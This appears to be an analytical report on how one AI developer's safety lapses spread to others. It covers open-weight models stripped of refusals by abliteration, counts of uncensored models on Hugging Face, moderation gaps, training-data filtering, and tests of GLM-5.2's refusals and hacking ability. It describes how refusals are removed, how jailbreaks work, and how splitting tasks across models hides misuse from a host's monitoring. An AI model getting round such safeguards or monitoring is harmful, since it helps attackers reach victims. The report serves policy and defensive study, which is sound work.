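# How one AI developer's safety lapses spread to others through open weights, shared APIs and common components

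## How AI developers depend on one another's models, services and code

Few organisations that offer an artificial intelligence (AI) product built all of it themselves. A company with a customer-service chatbot may rent its model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or download one that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek has published. It may run the model on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers and connect the parts with free software that other people maintain. The companies that train the models also depend on one another. They adapt one another's published models, train their own on one another's outputs, use the same code and file-sharing sites, and hire the same outside testers. If one company is careless about safety, it can therefore harm other companies, or people who have never heard of it.

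*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps these ties among about 9,700 organisations. It draws on more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, and uses a language model to extract the relationships they describe. The paper calls one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and calls the recipient downstream. An upstream developer therefore provides a model, service or component that downstream developers build on, and many firms are both upstream and downstream.

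The best-connected 10% of companies in the network account for about 80% of the ties between companies and about 85% of the ties that concern models. These figures are based on the number of documented relationships, not on money or users. The search started from 36 large model providers, so coverage is most thorough around the largest companies. Cen and colleagues suspect that weighting the ties by revenue would show even more concentration.

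### Weights, fine-tuning, APIs and distillation

A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Someone who copies the weights of DeepSeek's R1 onto sufficiently powerful computers can run the model without an internet connection. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer this term to "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

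Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. A legal publisher might train an open-weight model on a few thousand contracts until it drafts clauses in the house style. The resulting derivative model costs far less than one trained from scratch and keeps most of what the original learned, both good and bad.

An API (application programming interface) lets other people's programs query a model that stays on its provider's servers. For example, a travel website can send a customer's question to Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, and display the reply without having a copy of the model.

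Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A small company could send a large model a hundred thousand mathematics problems through an API and train its own model on the answers. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so rivals can distill a model even if its developer keeps it closed.

Developers normally make new models by reusing existing ones. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the ancestry of 109,211 models on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a site where people store and share models). About 90% of them descend from 161 original models. Most of the chains are short, but 42.8% of the models that others had built on were themselves fine-tuned from an earlier model. Hugging Face now holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in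 the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which also cites earlier work finding that dependencies between models are often implicit and that people track them poorly. A flaw in one of the 161 originals could therefore spread to many other models, though many of those may have hardly any users.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

A safeguard is any measure against harmful use, and it matters a great deal where the developer puts it.

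Some safeguards are part of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets the safeguards. During training, a developer can reward the model for declining dangerous requests until it does so consistently, a behavior known as refusal. A developer can also filter the training data, for instance by leaving out virology papers, so that the model never learns certain information. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such measures as "baked into the model parameters".

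Other safeguards belong to the service that hosts the model. An input filter screens each request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Account checks verify the customer's identity. The host also looks for patterns of misuse across conversations so that it can close accounts. These programs and staff procedures are separate from the model and do not change its weights.

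Anthropic's 2026 releases show the difference between a model and the service built around it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 hands certain requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that lacks the ability to carry them out. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes two configurations of one model. Much of what makes Fable fit for general use is therefore in the service, so a thief who copied the weights would get the model without the rerouting.

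Developers can publish filters alongside an open-weight model, and many downstream firms will welcome them, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who downloads the model can trivially switch them off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. This is an awkward admission for Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, because it is itself a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The claim is also slightly too strong, since the framework elsewhere ranks filtered training data among the most durable defences. Nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned, although a user can still give the model the missing information.

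A model's refusals carry over with its weights, but further training can weaken them. Özcan and colleagues stress that well-meaning users weaken them this way by accident, often without noticing.

Hosting a model does not make it safe. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a US government analysis, acknowledges that people get around hosted models' refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and that some providers let customers fine-tune through the API, which can have the same effect. But the host can monitor traffic and act on what it finds. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* identifies these abilities as the main difference between closed and open models.

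### Why nobody can recall a released model

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version for every user because the model ran on machines it controlled. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

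A model hub can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it or upload it elsewhere. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Theft of a closed model's weights would be just as permanent, without any of the preparation that a planned release allows. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025.

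A developer can't control a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to take any precautions beforehand. It can, for example, release the model in stages. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which the company first gave to vetted security partners, then offered more widely and through an API, and published as weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Permanently releasing a model's weights also has benefits. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patients' data in the building, and researchers can inspect the weights directly instead of relying on the developer's account of what the model does. The danger a release adds, which the field calls marginal risk, also depends on what was already available.

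### Safety lapses and spillovers

A safety lapse is a developer's failure to test, safeguard, secure or monitor a model or system adequately. Legal duties partly determine what counts as adequate in some places, but the industry has no common standard. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Publishing weights is not in itself a lapse, but publishing them without checking what the model can do once somebody has removed its refusals is much closer to one. Tse and colleagues treat that check as a necessary step.

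A spillover is a risk that one developer's lapse creates for other developers, their users or the public. It can take two quite different forms, which people often treat as one when they argue about AI safety.

One developer's lapse can harm the public through another firm's product. Suppose a start-up builds a tool for medical notes on an open-weight model that invents drug doses when a prompt is long. The tool inherits the flaw, so patients are at risk even if the start-up is as careful as ever.

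In the other form, one developer's lapse weakens another's own safety. An attacker might get in through a supplier's neglected server and steal the developer's access keys. Competitive pressure can do the same. If a rival skips three months of testing and wins the customers, the developer starts to see testing as optional. Bengio and colleagues define a race to the bottom as competition that drives actors to cut safety precautions step by step, and NTIA worried that open weights could set one off by letting some developers ignore good safety practice.

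An inherited flaw is fairly easy to demonstrate by giving the original model and its derivative the same prompts and comparing the results. Damage usually shows up in logs. Pressure to lower standards is much harder to show, because that requires knowing what the second developer would have done otherwise, and companies seldom publish the tests they decided not to run. Claims that one firm's recklessness lowered another's standards therefore deserve more suspicion than claims that a bug spread.

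Dependence also spreads safety improvements. NTIA notes that when outside auditors find a weakness in one model, other developers can learn to avoid it in theirs. Whether shared models, services and code make the systems built on them safer or less safe depends on what goes into them and on whether downstream developers adopt fixes.

### The three channels

Spillovers travel by released weights, by outputs that others obtain through an API, and by common components.

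A flaw in released weights passes to every derivative model unless the derivative's developer removes it. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models underlie a large share of applications, many products fail in the same way at about the same time, and a fix helps only the downstream developers who install it. Open weights can also harm developers who never use the model, because attackers can practise on it in private. NTIA cites a technique for defeating the safeguards of Meta's Llama 2 that also worked on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude.

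A developer that trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs receives the teacher's answers but not its weights or the host's filters and account checks. Whether the student learns the teacher's refusals depends largely on which answers the student's developer collects and keeps, and a developer seeking capability has little reason to collect refusals. Safety lapses can also pass from teacher to student if the teacher's developer was careless and the student's developer used the teacher's answers without checking them.

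Developers can share common components without exchanging models. These components include code libraries, model hubs and the firms that test models for several developers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes how a compromise of one piece of shared infrastructure can affect data preparation, model training and the service provided to customers all at once, even if the attacker did not target anything specific to AI. This is partly because a single automated build system may publish software packages, export model files and deploy new versions.

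In all three channels, the parties see little of each other's work. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that a participant in such a chain may not be able to see or control what the others' parts do, let alone see the whole. Partnership on AI adds that some responsibilities can be left with no one.

A hypothetical model, Alder, illustrates all three kinds of dependence. Its developer tests Alder's refusals only in English, and the model answers nearly anything in Swahili. The developer publishes the weights, and a tutoring company in Nairobi fine-tunes them into a homework helper with the same gap. The developer also sells access to Alder through an API, which a rival uses to collect half a million answers in a dozen languages, including many that Alder should have refused to give. The rival trains its own model on these answers, and that model gives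 them too. The developer also maintains a small free program for loading model files, which dozens of other laboratories have installed. Nobody has changed the password on the account that publishes the program's updates. An intruder guesses it and adds a few lines of code that copy access keys. The intruder then obtains the keys of the laboratories that install the next update, including some that had considered Alder and decided not to use it.

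## Copies of open models with the refusals removed

Meta and Google train their open-weight models, Llama and Gemma, to refuse dangerous requests. But more than a thousand Hugging Face accounts have published versions of these and other open models with the refusals deliberately removed. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. The most common removal method, abliteration, suppresses the internal signal that leads a model to refuse and leaves most of its other abilities intact.

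In May 2026 the Financial Times tried this with Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety. The newspaper's story, reprinted in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reports that altering Llama 3.3 took less than ten minutes with a free program and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. An altered version of Gemma 3 explained how to spread chlorine gas through a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

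The article gives no measure of how accurate the answers were, and toxicology references already list lethal doses of ricin. So the test showed that the refusals were gone, but it was weaker evidence of how dangerous the model had become. Alice also sells AI security services and benefits when such findings cause alarm. But Google didn't dispute the basic result, and called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

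Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the program, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in late 2025, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in showing that his program is popular.

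It isn't clear that Meta or Google committed a safety lapse, because their safeguards worked in the versions they published and other people removed them. But both companies knew that this would happen, so it matters whether they checked beforehand what their models could do without refusals. Google told the Financial Times that its open models go through "rigorous internal safety evaluations". Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses open models before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. These statements don't show whether the evaluations included copies with the refusals removed.

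### How many altered copies there are

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News.

Other counts differ because researchers define an altered model differently. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers uploads to Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched for telltale words, collected 17,727 candidates and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sort them. The final count was 3,471 originals, whose makers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly made so that the models would run on ordinary computers. GPT-5 rejected 30% of the candidates as false hits. Nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, so the totals are approximate.

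Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories (folders on the hub that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts as of September 2025. His search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock" as well as "uncensored". 10a Labs threw out many false hits, so his total may well include some models that refuse as much as before. According to 10a Labs, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, found about 11,000 using a machine-learning method. Each of these totals is less than 1% of the more than two million models on the hub.

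The growth is easier to establish than the total. Sokhansanj saw new altered models appear faster and faster through 2024 and then noticed a slowdown in the summer of 2025. Weidmann released his program that autumn. According to 10a Labs, people had published about 89 original altered models a month before then, and they published about 338 a month afterwards. His program accounted for 54% of the new ones in early 2026. On those figures, output by other methods also rose, to something like 150 a month, so the program probably explains much of the increase but not all of it. (10a Labs could not identify the method behind a fifth of the originals, and some of those may be the program's work too.)

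Weidmann's figure of 3,500 looks high compared with the count from 10a Labs, which found only about 1,500 new originals, made by any method, between November 2025 and early March 2026. Either production sped up a great deal in the spring, he counted repackaged copies, or 10a Labs missed many models.

Llama is the most common starting point. Among the altered models of Western origin whose base 10a Labs could identify, 52% come from Llama and 17% from Gemma. Western models make up 57% of the whole collection, so roughly three in ten altered models come from Llama and one in ten from Gemma. Sokhansanj found a larger share for Llama, about half, partly because his data end earlier. Chinese models, above all Alibaba's Qwen, have since caught up, which 10a Labs attributes to Qwen's wide use rather than to any preference among the people who alter models. A developer whose open model becomes popular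 should therefore expect altered copies, however well it trained the original.

Download figures give some idea of the models' reach, but not of how many people use them. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across his whole collection, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and one person may download the same model many times, for example each time they start a new rented computer. The five accounts whose models were downloaded most accounted for 60.6% of the downloads, and the top 20 for 85.8%.

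Most altered models are also fairly small. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about eight billion weights, and a model that size fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Their small size makes these models easy to run in private but much less capable than the best hosted models.

### What the altered models answer

Sokhansanj also tested whether altered models answer as freely as their labels suggest. He couldn't run all 8,608, so he chose 20 from a range of model families, favouring large and recent models, and added five unaltered models for comparison. He gave each model 50 requests, which DeepSeek's R1 had drafted and he had revised by hand. They covered harmful instructions, stereotyping, misinformation and breaches of EU or Chinese rules, and almost none used a trick to get around a refusal. GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied, at least in part. On a sample of 300 answers,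 its verdicts matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the altered models, from an earlier preprint.) The gap was widest for harmful instructions such as designing a phishing message, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. It was narrowest for requests that invited bias. About 3% of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense, compared with none of the unaltered models' answers, so the edits did little visible damage.

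Size made no consistent difference to compliance, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as models with 70 billion. Strong refusals in the original model didn't reliably reduce compliance after alteration either. Unaltered Llama models refused well and their altered versions were among the less compliant, but unaltered Qwen models refused even more, and some of their altered versions were among the most compliant. A version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs complied with 39% of the requests even before its refusals were removed.

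Twenty models are a small sample, and Sokhansanj calls the results indicative. The study also measures whether models answer, not whether the answers would work, so a model that gives useless instructions for a bomb still counts as compliant. The experiment does establish that the labels are mostly accurate and that a user doesn't need any skill with prompts to get an answer.

It's much harder to find out what people do with these models, because they run on private computers and the original developers never see the conversations. NPR collected some anecdotes. Several accounts on X claimed to have made pornography with abliterated models, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for Weidmann's program. None of this shows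 that a crime succeeded only because of an altered model.

10a Labs looked for more systematic evidence on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an altered model and classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The largest group, 37%, was general chatbots. This classification also relied on a language model without human checks. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a like) in total, or roughly seven each, so many are probably hobby projects with hardly any users.

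The number of these applications released each month rose from about 30 in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025, and the rise began before Weidmann released his program. 10a Labs links it to the spread of software that installs a ready-packaged model with a single command. About 30% of the applications use one family of altered models, which that software offers by default. If the company is right, the rise depends more on how easy altered models are to install than on how many exist, which affects what a hub could achieve by removing some of them.

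People also have decent reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security researchers need to reproduce attacks to defend against them, and Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US government-backed counterterrorism centre, told NPR that police might use an altered model to simulate a terrorist plot. Weidmann, who compares AI models to search engines, objects to a handful of companies deciding what everybody else may ask. He says that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

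That is a serious argument against letting a few companies control AI, but a weaker one for releasing every capability. The comparison with search engines also fails in one respect, because a search engine doesn't encourage a lonely and angry user. Hunter worried mainly about the encouragement that altered models give, and he described one that responded enthusiastically to the idea of building a bomb.

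A company that hosts a chatbot can fix a weakness once it learns of it, but Meta can't fix a copy of Llama on somebody's laptop. Hosted chatbots are still imperfect, and NPR notes that users have planned mass violence with popular ones.

### Moderation on Hugging Face

If the original developer can't act, Hugging Face might be able to. Its content policy prohibits material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The policy also prohibits attempts to generate malicious code, and the company can permanently close accounts that violate it. The policy is hard to apply to an altered Llama, which will help write malware if asked but will also help with crime novels and tax questions. Its maker can plausibly say that it wasn't designed for any of these in particular.

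Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, looked at how the company applies the policy. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised as altered for offensive cyberattacks. In November, the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, behind a page where users must accept conditions. The uploader also had several similar models there and had updated one only days earlier. Other uploaders openly offered models for offensive hacking, and the makers of one said they had tested whether it could produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

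The removal suggests that Hugging Face bans models based on what their uploaders say they are for. An uploader can easily get around such a rule by publishing the same weights under a blander name, and Hugging Face apparently doesn't enforce it consistently. Part of the reason is volume, since the site had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July. Hugging Face also argues in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that models are harder to moderate than ordinary content because judging their risks takes in-depth analysis. That is true of an altered general-purpose model, but it is a poor excuse for missing a model whose description offers it for cyberattacks.

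Image tools are a clearer test because Hugging Face runs many of them on its own service and can control their use. The non-profit AI Forensics tried nine of the most popular image editors on the site in June 2026, and seven of them undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture on request. Only 3% of the tools it audited screened their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Hugging Face's policy bans sexual images made without the subject's consent, and the company could have placed filters around these tools, as the hosts of closed models do.

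Even when one hub enforces its rules strictly, users can upload the deleted models to another. After changing its rules, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had reuploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face.

10a Labs expects much the same with altered language models. Other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average, so deleting the original leaves the copies in place, often on other accounts and in another format. The number varies widely, and one producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 of the copies. The company still concluded from the average that acting against the people who make altered models barely reduces the supply.

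The company's own data make removals look more promising than that conclusion implies. More than a thousand accounts produce altered models, but only three made 52% of the repackaged copies, and two of those three seem to belong to the same team. If application builders mostly take whatever is easiest to install, action against a few large repackagers could noticeably reduce casual use. One of the three has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says those models persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many people still find them. A replacement could set up in a few weeks, though, because repackaging is largely automated.

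Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar distinction to Stokel-Walker. He said that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from distributing the result to everybody. Moderation is most useful against the much larger number of people who would not make the effort to remove the safeguards themselves.

Some of the supply is already outside the hubs' control. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans material that directly supports active attacks, but allows source code that could help to develop malware because of its educational value. Weidmann is preparing for hubs to remove abliterated models and wants his program to remain available if they do. Companies have also begun to sell access. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted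 models. A year later, SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* described a company that offers altered models, including GLM-5.3, through a website and an API. The company says it wants to help defenders test their systems, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. A business like this can at least see what its customers ask, so a regulator could hold it responsible.

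### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Neither the developer nor the hub can do much about copies that already exist, so some researchers want to make the weights less useful to criminals before release. The most developed approach is to filter the training data.

Removing a refusal is quick because the model already has the knowledge needed to answer. If the model never learned how to culture a dangerous virus, it can only guess once its refusals are removed. To make it useful, someone would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more work and expertise than running Weidmann's program. Casper and colleagues explain that the filtering has to come early because models pick up most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn from an enormous collection of text, and researchers have found it difficult to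 remove knowledge afterwards.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues screened the pretraining text in several stages and trained models on what was left, according to Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien. The screening needed less than 1% as much computing power as the training that followed, so the extra computing is little reason to skip it. The models knew substantially less about topics relevant to biological weapons. The main drawback was that the filter also discarded many harmless documents, which would matter to a developer that wants its model to help biologists.

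Casper and colleagues conclude from this and similar studies that filtering an entire scientific field out of a model's training data can give it a fairly durable safeguard against attempts to teach it harmful behaviour from a few examples. But they write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and further training, so the realistic aim is to make this too laborious for most people.

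Users can also get around filtering without further training the model, by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. Someone who already has the relevant papers can paste them in, or connect the model to a search tool, and a capable model can then reason from the text. Filtering therefore protects best against people who wouldn't know which papers to look for, and would probably do little more than inconvenience a trained virologist with bad intentions.

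Filtering training data has also had uneven results. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data of its gpt-oss models, according to The Irish Times, but Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues in which one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter a lot. It's hard to be more exact because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it.

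Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised another objection, telling the Financial Times that a model that has never seen dangerous material might be "naive" and fail to notice when somebody is using it for harm. This objection is fair for a hosted model, whose refusals depend on recognising a bad request, but weaker for an open model, because people who want to misuse it will have removed the refusals anyway.

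### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data works best when dangerous knowledge forms a distinct body of facts that most users never need. Parts of virology come close to this. A model can draft contracts, teach French and write software without training on papers about how viruses spread between mammals, so removing those papers makes it less useful only to a small group of specialists. The filter also has to be broad. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, removing whole scientific or engineering fields was effective, but attempts to remove narrower scientific topics were not, presumably because a model can infer a small amount of missing material from related text.

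Hacking, by contrast, relies on knowledge that is also needed for legitimate work. An attacker breaking into a web browser and an engineer repairing it both have to understand how the browser handles memory, where programmers tend to make mistakes and how to test whether a mistake matters. A developer could filter hacking manuals out of the training data, but the model would still learn most of what it needed from ordinary programming textbooks, bug reports and security updates. Removing those too would make the model worse at writing software, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive security as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can work.

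In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on known weaknesses in web browsers, and the model wrote a working attack in 12% of attempts, Stokel-Walker reports. In separate tests, with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request. The browser weaknesses were already public, so keeping a browser up to date should give some protection, but many people and companies don't update theirs.

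Filtering training data does not preserve a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues found that its effects were much less durable for general tendencies, such as how readily a model uses toxic language or refuses a harmful request, than for technical knowledge. A developer could filter biology data and use ordinary refusal training for everything else, but it should assume that the refusals will be removed soon after release.

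### Making the weights resist edits

Another approach, called tamper-resistant training, is to let the model learn dangerous things but try to make its safeguards harder to remove. Developers try to arrange the weights so that later attempts to restore a harmful ability fail or require a great deal of work. A related method, unlearning, is meant to erase particular knowledge from a model that has already acquired it. Both appeal to developers because they might preserve the useful material that a broad filter removes.

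So far these methods have mostly not lived up to their promise. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that critics fault the methods either for weakening useful abilities or for failing when somebody tries to get around them. The paper argues that it is far too early to give up on the methods, and that companies that publish open models should invest as seriously in safeguards as in releases.

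Expert opinion had changed little by the summer of 2026. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls careful selection of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". It still lists reliable unlearning among the things researchers need to develop, along with tests to confirm that nobody can easily train the erased knowledge back in. It also advises governments to prepare for misuse, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, because they can't rely on prevention alone once the weights are public.

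### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't stop people from altering its model can still test what an altered version could do. Before release, it can remove the model's refusals, train it further on harmful tasks and measure how capable it becomes. The developer learns far more about an open-weight release this way than by testing the version with refusals intact, because malicious users will discard that version.

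OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety tests. Özcan and colleagues describe how it deliberately fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions. The company concluded that even this version was not "substantially" more dangerous than already available open or closed models, and released gpt-oss. Hundreds of abliterated versions have appeared since. If OpenAI's tests were sound, those copies pose roughly the risk it expected and accepted when it released the model.

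The tests can't guarantee that outsiders won't do better. People will go on working with the weights for years, using methods that didn't exist when OpenAI ran its tests, and some may connect the model to tools that make it more capable. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI measured the danger against whatever else was on the market, which they call a moving target, and that it made the decision under its own rules without external oversight.

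Even so, OpenAI asked the right question and published its conclusions. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Both developers may have run some privately and been satisfied with the results, but the companies and people affected by the altered copies cannot check.

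## GLM-5.2: a capable open model with few refusals

Someone who wants Llama's help with a cyberattack first has to find or make a copy that doesn't refuse. That step was often unnecessary with GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026. The model refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave it in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons). According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI also put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in these fields.

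Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. This is a good sign for Anthropic's safeguards, but it makes the two models' abilities harder to compare, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got more mixed results. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. Testers first gave the model 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a public jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around refusals. They then gave it ten longer tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's engine into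 a working attack. GLM-5.2 never refused during these tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 turns.

The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. A security researcher and a criminal can ask for the same exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in the same words, and a model that refuses mainly when users state a malicious motive will help both. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with hacking when the user states no such motive. SaferAI may have found no refusals because its tasks were more like the ExploitBench exercises than the blunt requests.

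In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models that CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results show how willing the model was to answer, not how dangerous its answers were.

GLM-5.2 has had some safety work. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also tried 31 public methods of hijacking it while it worked with emails and documents, and none succeeded. But CAISI tested the weights as Z.AI published them, and someone who removed the refusals to misuse the model would meet even less resistance.

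It's hard to tell whether Z.AI tested the model inadequately or published nothing about its tests. The company reported no results of its own on hacking ability or safeguards. The Next Web notes that Z.AI also published no safety framework for the model and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions. The public therefore has less information about this model than it had about OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### The substitution argument

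If Claude refuses to help someone write ransomware but GLM-5.2 gives them help of similar quality, the victims are no safer. The help a misuser can get depends on the most capable model that will provide it. Z.AI's choices can therefore make Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards less valuable without any change to Claude or ChatGPT.

The table compares the models' quality using some of CAISI's scores, in per cent. CAISI tested the closed models without their usual filters to minimise the effect of refusals on the scores. CTF-Archive is a collection of difficult hacking puzzles, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

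| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 | 95.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 is about as good as the closed models at answering science questions but clearly worse at hacking. On ExploitBench it scores roughly half as much as GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 refused all criminals, they could still use GLM-5.2, so OpenAI's safeguards would withhold about half of what its model can do on this measure. Damage isn't proportional to benchmark scores, though, and the weaker model may be good enough for a crime that needs only modest skill, such as a phishing campaign.

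The risk GLM-5.2 added also depends on what a misuser would have used without it. CAISI thinks it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model that was already available, scored about 32% on CTF-Archive (an estimate from part of the test), against 39% for GLM-5.2, which is a real but not dramatic increase. Comparing GLM-5.2 with an equally capable closed model would understate the added risk, because a criminal could not use the closed model as freely.

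The capable model with the weakest safeguards may be a closed one. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Until those companies fix the weaknesses, someone who wants to misuse a model might find Gemini more useful than GLM-5.2.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in 2024 that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own. A person might give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a project to a strong, well-guarded model and the openly harmful parts to a weaker, permissive one. The result could be better than the permissive model would produce alone, so GLM-5.2's own scores don't set an upper limit on the harm it can contribute to. Splitting the work also makes misuse harder for a host to recognise. OpenAI can look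 for suspicious patterns in a customer's requests to ChatGPT, but it can't see what the same customer asks a private copy of GLM-5.2.

### How long it takes open models to catch up

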